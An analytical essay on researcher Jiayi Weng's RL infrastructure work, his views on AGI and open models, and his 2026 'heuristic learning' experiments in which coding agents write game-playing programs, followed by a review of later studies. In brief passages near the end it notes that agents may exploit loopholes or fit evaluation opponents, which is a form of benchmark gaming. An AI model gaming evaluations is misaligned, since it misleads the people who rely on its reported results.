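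But by the same arithmetic, better judgement helps too. If better researchers pick ideas with a 10% chance of working, they need only 30 tests for a 96% chance that at least one works. At the scale of a frontier model, where each test can be very expensive, picking better ideas may be the cheaper way to improve.

Weng's best-known evidence is DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. He says most competitors had little effect on daily work at OpenAI, but DeepSeek's claims on Twitter about its speed were a warning because OpenAI was iterating more slowly. *Insights from the Jiayi Weng Interview* also attributes to him the claim that DeepSeek's internal infrastructure is very good, but in the English transcript the interviewer says this. Weng relied on DeepSeek's public statements, so his account is better evidence of what worried OpenAI than of why DeepSeek's models were good.

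OpenAI responded by rebuilding its RL infrastructure. The old system was more than three years old and full of shortcuts. As the company grew, people with different knowledge of the code had added parts that didn't fit together. Weng's team wanted to settle the overall design first and keep the code small, so that a researcher could start an experiment by changing a setting. A company wouldn't take on such a rebuild unless slow experiments were a serious problem, but that doesn't mean they held OpenAI back more than a shortage of ideas would have.

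Other people who build these systems also find infrastructure a serious constraint. PyTorch's *Supercharging LLMs* reports that coordination, stability and reproducibility often become the bottleneck once RL runs on hundreds of GPUs, though the developers who wrote it were introducing their own RL library. One reason, according to Web Directions' *From GPT-4.1 to 5.1*, a summary of an interview with OpenAI's Josh McGrath, is that every task in an RL run can have its own way of grading answers, so more can go wrong than in pretraining.

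Computing power is a rival explanation for OpenAI's progress. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports that performance kept improving with more compute for RL. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of OpenAI's gains entirely to post-training and more RL compute, on the grounds that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model. This supports Weng's choice of field, but it doesn't separate his contribution from that of the hardware, because a lab needs both more GPUs and software good enough to use them.

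Data and algorithms matter as well. Patel and Kourabi (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, call data a "moat", an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. The reasoning models also depended on changing the reward from human preferences to whether the answer to a maths or programming problem is correct. Running RLHF faster would not have produced that change. Even DeepSeek is a mixed example, because a new algorithm, GRPO, reduced the demands on its infrastructure. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, which removes the need for one of PPO's four networks.

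Weng makes some exceptions himself. He says it is worth having someone like "Alec" (presumably Alec Radford, who led the work on GPT-1) spend time thinking, and that people develop a sense for good research after years in the field. He also says that startups iterate much faster than OpenAI because they have less code and fewer uses to support. Those startups have not overtaken OpenAI, which suggests that speed is not the only thing that matters.

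His thesis is more convincing as a claim about what a leading lab is short of. OpenAI already had experienced researchers, ample computing power and plenty of ideas to try, so another good infrastructure engineer may well have helped it more than another researcher. A lab without those advantages could fix all its bugs and still lack good ideas to test.

A 2026 OpenAI job advertisement, *Software Engineer, RL Training Infra*, suggests that the two kinds of work are hard to separate. The team's duties include keeping the final RL run going and deciding which improvements can go into it. The engineer has to trace failures through the model's behaviour, its training data and the hardware, and then form hypotheses about the cause.

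### Weng's current position

The public evidence doesn't settle whether Weng still worked at OpenAI in December 2026. In the November 2025 version of his website, Weng describes himself as a research engineer on the Post-Training team. A January 2026 copy of his résumé lists him at OpenAI from July 2022 to "now", but the text is probably older, because it gives Tianshou 8,686 GitHub stars, close to the library's total in mid-2025.

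His job seems to have already changed by the time of the interview, which was recorded in 2025. In it, he contrasts the post-training group, which has firm deadlines, with his own group, which was rebuilding the infrastructure and could plan for the longer term. He also says he was no longer in a core position. He had probably moved to infrastructure work that post-training depended on, and either kept his old affiliation or hadn't updated his website.

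Sources disagree about whether Weng has left OpenAI. *Jiayi Weng* (2026), a third-party note of 10 May on *Learning Beyond Gradients*, his essay about learning through code, calls him "former OpenAI" without giving evidence. Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing's *Heuristic Learning*, an article on the same essay, calls him an OpenAI researcher. Weng doesn't name an employer in the essay. He writes that his views don't represent any company and that he maintains EnvPool in his spare time, which suggests that he had a job.

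Weng had probably not left OpenAI by the time of the essay, because his own statements are stronger evidence than the unsupported word "former". But those statements all date from 2025, and he could have changed jobs since.

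## Public views and the 2026 essay on learning through code

### AGI and the order of replacement

In the WhynotTV interview, recorded in 2025, Weng defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do 80 or 90 per cent of the tasks he finds meaningful. He doesn't hold to this definition very firmly, and mentions a joke at OpenAI that any 15 people there will give you 20 definitions.

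By this standard AGI had not arrived, because Weng would still worry about letting a model change his infrastructure code directly. *Jiayi Weng on OpenAI & AI Infrastructure* gives two reasons: models see very little such code in training, and testing a change is slow and expensive. *Insights from the Jiayi Weng Interview* adds that a model inside a company has much less context than an employee. When OpenAI's staff first used o1, then known internally as Strawberry, they thought it would take their jobs or at least clean up their messy code. A year or two later not much had changed, and he concluded that people overreact to new models.

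He still expected AI to replace most of them eventually. Researchers would go first, then infrastructure engineers, while sales staff would be harder to replace because someone has to persuade the customer to pay. This order follows from his belief that ideas are easy to come up with but hard to test correctly. He also imagines an agent with unlimited context as a company's CEO, since large organisations struggle to keep everyone equally informed. Yet he calls OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, perhaps the hardest person in AI to replace, because so much of his job is raising money and winning people over.

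The remark that little had changed now looks dated. By May 2026 Weng himself was letting a coding agent run hundreds of experiments with nobody checking the intermediate results. Proposing a change, testing it and working out why it failed is a large part of a researcher's job, so the agent's work supports the first step in his order. It is weaker evidence about infrastructure engineers, because his experiments used games, where feedback is quick and mistakes do little harm. The agent also wrote the tests and logging tools for its experiments, so the two jobs may not disappear one after the other. On AGI, his main counterexample was infrastructure code, and the agents of late 2026 are much stronger than the ones he was describing.

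Weng says nothing about AI regulation, alignment or catastrophic risk in either the English transcript or the essay. He comes closest when discussing determinism. He believes the future is already fixed, and says a machine that could predict it would be a disaster for the individual, because all value systems would collapse.

### Closed models, open tools

The interviewer asks whether OpenAI's secrecy conflicts with Weng's old wish to close the information gap. Weng says he still loves open source, but that OpenAI couldn't survive if it gave away its best model.

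*Insights from the Jiayi Weng Interview* presents this as a game theory problem, assuming that the best models are expensive to train and that some people will always put profit first. If OpenAI published its best model, a rival could improve it a little, keep the new version closed and take the profits. Investors would then leave, and OpenAI couldn't afford to train the next one. Weng therefore thinks the way to share the benefits is to sell products as cheaply as possible. He believes free ChatGPT does more for most people than model weights they don't know how to use.

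But cheap access closes only part of the information gap. Tianshou and his coursework helped people learn to do something themselves, whereas using a free chatbot doesn't teach anyone how OpenAI trained it. DeepSeek is also an awkward case for his argument, because it was the competitor whose speed worried OpenAI even though it publishes its weights. Weng agrees that DeepSeek made OpenAI re-evaluate its position. The interviewer adds that if AGI is still far off, feedback from an open community might help OpenAI reach it sooner. Weng accepts that this could work, but expects rivals to use what OpenAI shares and share nothing back.

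His argument is strongest for the newest model and weaker for older ones. Training software falls in between, because it could help a rival catch up. John Schulman once asked him whether he wanted to open-source OpenAI's RL infrastructure, and Weng thought it would be bad for the company. He says he would be very happy to release it if OpenAI had unlimited resources.

Since his third year of high school, Weng has thought of life as a game scored by how many people remember his name, which for him means doing things that are useful to them. He pursued this first through open-source tools and then through credits on OpenAI's releases. The host objected that this is just another external standard, like the grades and titles Weng says he wanted to escape. Weng answered that sincere appreciation is different from a ranking.

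### How heuristic learning works

Weng published *Learning Beyond Gradients* on 8 May 2026, giving his personal views and not OpenAI's. The essay grew out of his efforts to check automatically that the games in EnvPool still behaved correctly. Running a neural network for every test took too much computation, and a player making random moves never gets far enough to reveal many bugs. He needed hand-written rules that took little computation and could play reasonably well.

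He asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write them using GPT-5.4. At first he asked only for a strategy that solved Breakout, and the result was mediocre. A low score didn't show whether the program had the controls wrong, misread the screen or just played badly. So he asked Codex to maintain a whole experiment. Codex tested what each action did, wrote code to locate the objects, played full games, logged the scores and recorded videos. Then it looked for the cause of each failure, edited the program, simplified it and checked that it still worked.

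Weng calls this process *heuristic learning*. It has the same loop of action and feedback as deep RL, but the agent reads the rewards, logs, videos and test results and then rewrites the code, whereas deep RL makes many small changes to a neural network's weights. One good edit can change the whole strategy, and a person can read the resulting code. The agent's own weights stay fixed.

The comparison with deep RL is uneven, however. A new network starts with random weights, while GPT-5.4 could already program and had almost certainly been trained on text about Atari games.

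Weng's larger interest is *continual learning*, which means acquiring new skills without losing old ones. Neural networks are prone to *catastrophic forgetting*, because training on a new task can overwrite the weights that an old one relied on. Programmers can instead store an old skill as code and protect it with a test. The third-party note *Jiayi Weng* objects that a new rule can still break the behaviour of an old one, a problem Weng also lists in the essay. He claims that code makes forgetting an engineering problem, which programmers can manage with tests, saved replays and earlier versions. Those tools only protect the behaviour that someone thought to test.

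He also says hand-written rules lost favour because people could write them but struggled to maintain them. Each new rule broke something else, until nobody dared to delete anything. Coding agents make that maintenance much easier. In his account, they are limited by how many interdependent rules, tests and past constraints they can keep track of in one edit, which he calls *coupling complexity*. A program that only accumulates patches will eventually exceed that limit, so the agent also has to keep simplifying the code.

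### Breakout, step by step

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Clearing two walls gives the maximum score of 864. Codex's first version read the positions of the ball and paddle from the game's 128 bytes of memory. It predicted where the ball would come down, including bounces off the side walls, and moved the paddle there. This version scored 99.

**387.** Codex removed an offset that had made the paddle aim slightly away from the predicted landing point. The paddle then returned the ball reliably, but the ball settled into a repeating path that hit no more bricks.

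**507.** Codex added a rule to break the loop. After 1,024 steps without a reward, the program shifted its target by 12 pixels to one side, then 12 to the other, then 6 each way, changing every 256 steps. Hitting the ball with a different part of the paddle sent it on a new path.

**839.** The paddle overshot when the ball was low and fast. The program had been aiming for where the ball would be in six steps, and Codex cut this to three for fast balls.

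The 12-pixel shift was now pulling the paddle away from the ball near the end of the game. After the first wall, Codex made the shift shrink over the last eight steps before the ball arrived, so it was down to 6 pixels with four steps to go. Codex also added a 2-pixel correction for the delay between an action and the paddle's movement. The final program scored 864 in all three test games.

Codex then replaced the memory reader with code that found the ball, paddle and bricks by colour on the screen. This version reached 864 after 14,504 steps of its own. Weng warns against describing this as learning Breakout from the screen in 14,504 steps, because Codex had already worked out the strategy using the game's memory.

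His result on Ant, MuJoCo's four-legged robot, needs a similar qualification. Codex began with a rhythmic gait that scored about 2,290 and tuned it to 3,162. The big improvement came from planning. At every step, the program tried dozens of small corrections in its own copy of the simulator, looked a few steps ahead and used the best one. It eventually averaged about 6,000, which Weng describes as within the usual range for deep RL. But an ordinary deep RL policy doesn't test its moves in a simulator before making them.

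### The Atari57 test

Weng ran the same process on Atari57, a standard set of 57 games, to find out whether Breakout was a lucky choice. Codex could read the game's memory in one mode and only the screen in the other, and he ran each mode three times per game, for a total of 342 searches. Nobody gave Codex hints during the searches. It could not train a neural network or read the games' source code, and every step it played counted towards its total.

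The results use the *human-normalised score*, which is usually calculated as

(program's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

A score of 0 therefore equals random play, and 1 matches the human reference. If random play earns 100 points and the human 1,100, a program with 420 points gets 0.32. Weng reports the median across games, so a few huge scores don't offset poor results elsewhere.

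| Method | About 1 million steps | About 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, from the screen | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Codex, from memory | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| PPO, OpenAI Baselines | lower | 0.88 |
| PPO, CleanRL with EnvPool | lower | 0.92 |

The Codex figures in the last column are from 9.7 million steps. Codex was well ahead early on, but both PPO programs had overtaken it by the end. Weng also gives a median of 1.18 based on the best of six attempts at each game, which isn't a fair comparison with PPO.

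The median also hides large differences between games. Codex's rules did relatively well on Asterix, Bowling and Tennis, while PPO was much stronger on Atlantis, Video Pinball and Road Runner.

The comparison counts only game steps and leaves out the computing power that Codex used to read logs, watch videos and write code. It therefore shows that heuristic learning can need fewer game steps, but not that it uses less computing power overall.

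Montezuma's Revenge, a game of long routes through rooms full of traps, shows another limit. One run scored 400 points by replaying a fixed sequence of 86 multi-step moves without reacting to the screen. Weng had turned off random action repeats, which would probably have thrown such a route off course. He calls this a boundary case and thinks such games need programs that can search, recover from mistakes and remember more.

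He also couldn't imagine an agent solving ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, in pure Python without a neural network. An X post, *Phase 2 of my heuristic-learning ImageNet-10 experiment*, describes an attempt, inspired by the essay, to build a rule-based vision system with Claude Code and Codex. The full benchmark has a thousand categories, so even a good result on ten wouldn't prove Weng wrong.

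Weng proposes combining code with neural networks. Code would adapt quickly to new experience and turn it into clean data, and a neural network would periodically train on that data. In a robot, small networks would recognise objects while code handled safety limits and recovery from falls. Weng calls this a candidate for the next paradigm after RL with verifiable rewards, which is used to train reasoning models. A tweet that helped spread the essay called it "mostly a bearish take on RL", but Weng expects agents trained with RL to edit the code.

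### Earlier work on policies as programs

Researchers had been writing policies as programs for years. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) first trained a neural network to drive a simulated racing car. They then searched for a readable program that behaved like the network, which still did most of the learning.

*Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (Kuang, Rong and colleagues, 2025), a closer forerunner, appeared nine months before Weng's essay. In it, a language model repeatedly edited Python programs for three Atari games. The programs scored 21 on Pong, the maximum, and 353 on Breakout. They received the objects' coordinates directly, and the researchers supplied a code outline and strategy hints. On Pong, the best score rose from 7 to 21 when the model received the result of a full game as well as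 feedback from short stretches of play. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026), which appeared two months before the essay, covers the same three games and also reports that the model often found compact tricks specific to each one.

Weng was not the first to have a language model improve a program that plays Atari games, but he gave the agent much more of the work, including finding the objects and designing the tests, and tried it on 57 games instead of three. His argument about the work of maintaining code gives a reason to expect the method to keep improving as coding agents improve.

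### Tests since May 2026

In the same month as Weng's essay, *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) examined when Python policies written by a language model could replace standard RL algorithms. The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) discussed Weng's argument in June, but treated learning through code as a complement to training networks. It also warned that systems that learn this way can accumulate false memories and skills that fit only past cases.

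*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) is the most useful test of heuristic learning outside games. It uses Weng's term without citing him, and acknowledges support from OpenAI. Coding agents wrote controllers for 13 simulated fluid problems, such as reducing drag behind a cylinder, with the same simulation budget as deep RL. The best controllers beat the strongest deep RL result on eight problems, matched it on two and fell short on three.

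The code was also easy to adapt. A controller for five jets acting on a falling liquid film worked with ten jets after a limited further search that changed only a few numbers. Using Codex cost an average of $11.90 per problem, a kind of figure that Weng's comparison omits. Garnier and colleagues worried about loopholes, so they also banned agents from copying the simulator to look ahead, a rule that Weng's Ant program would probably have broken.

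Other benchmarks suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal. In *EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), four agents each had 128 practice episodes on 16 tasks and were then scored on hidden test cases, which guards against programs that merely fit the practice cases. GPT-5.5 came first or second on every task. On a two-legged walking task it scored 249, while the other three scored between −16 and −97 and random actions scored −101. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be luck.

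Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built directly on Weng's essay in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* They took 12 games from Tsinghua's annual programming competition and had agents write programs to play against 1,920 archived human entries. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, reached first place in six games. No agent came first in the other six, which mostly had more complicated rules. The agents could check their rank against the same opponents up to 16 times as they worked, so some of the gains may come from fitting those particular opponents.

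Yang and colleagues' results support two parts of Weng's account. The agent did better with detailed replays than with only wins and losses, as he would expect. It also found complicated games harder, which fits his idea of coupling complexity. More practice didn't reliably help. When they tripled the budget for one model on four difficult games, it improved on two and stayed the same on the other two, but won none.

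The strongest results so far come from Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*. They used Codex with the newer GPT-6 Astra and beat standard RL methods that don't model the environment on 15 of 16 tasks. Codex reached the target on one maze task in 1,789 steps, compared with 400,000 for DreamerV3, an RL method that learns a model of its environment. But Codex could read the environment's source code, a big advantage that Weng had forbidden in his Atari test and that a robot in the real world wouldn't have. The method was also weaker at precise movement. It averaged 60 on simulated walking and running tasks where only recorded data was available to learn from, compared with 81 for the best RL method.

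Most of these experiments, including Weng's own, test how well an agent can solve one task at a time. Weng's produced a separate program for each game. The experiments are good evidence that coding agents can write strong policies with little practice, but much weaker evidence for his claim about continual learning, which would require a single system to take on one task after another and keep its old skills. Yang and colleagues list continual learning among the topics they plan to study.
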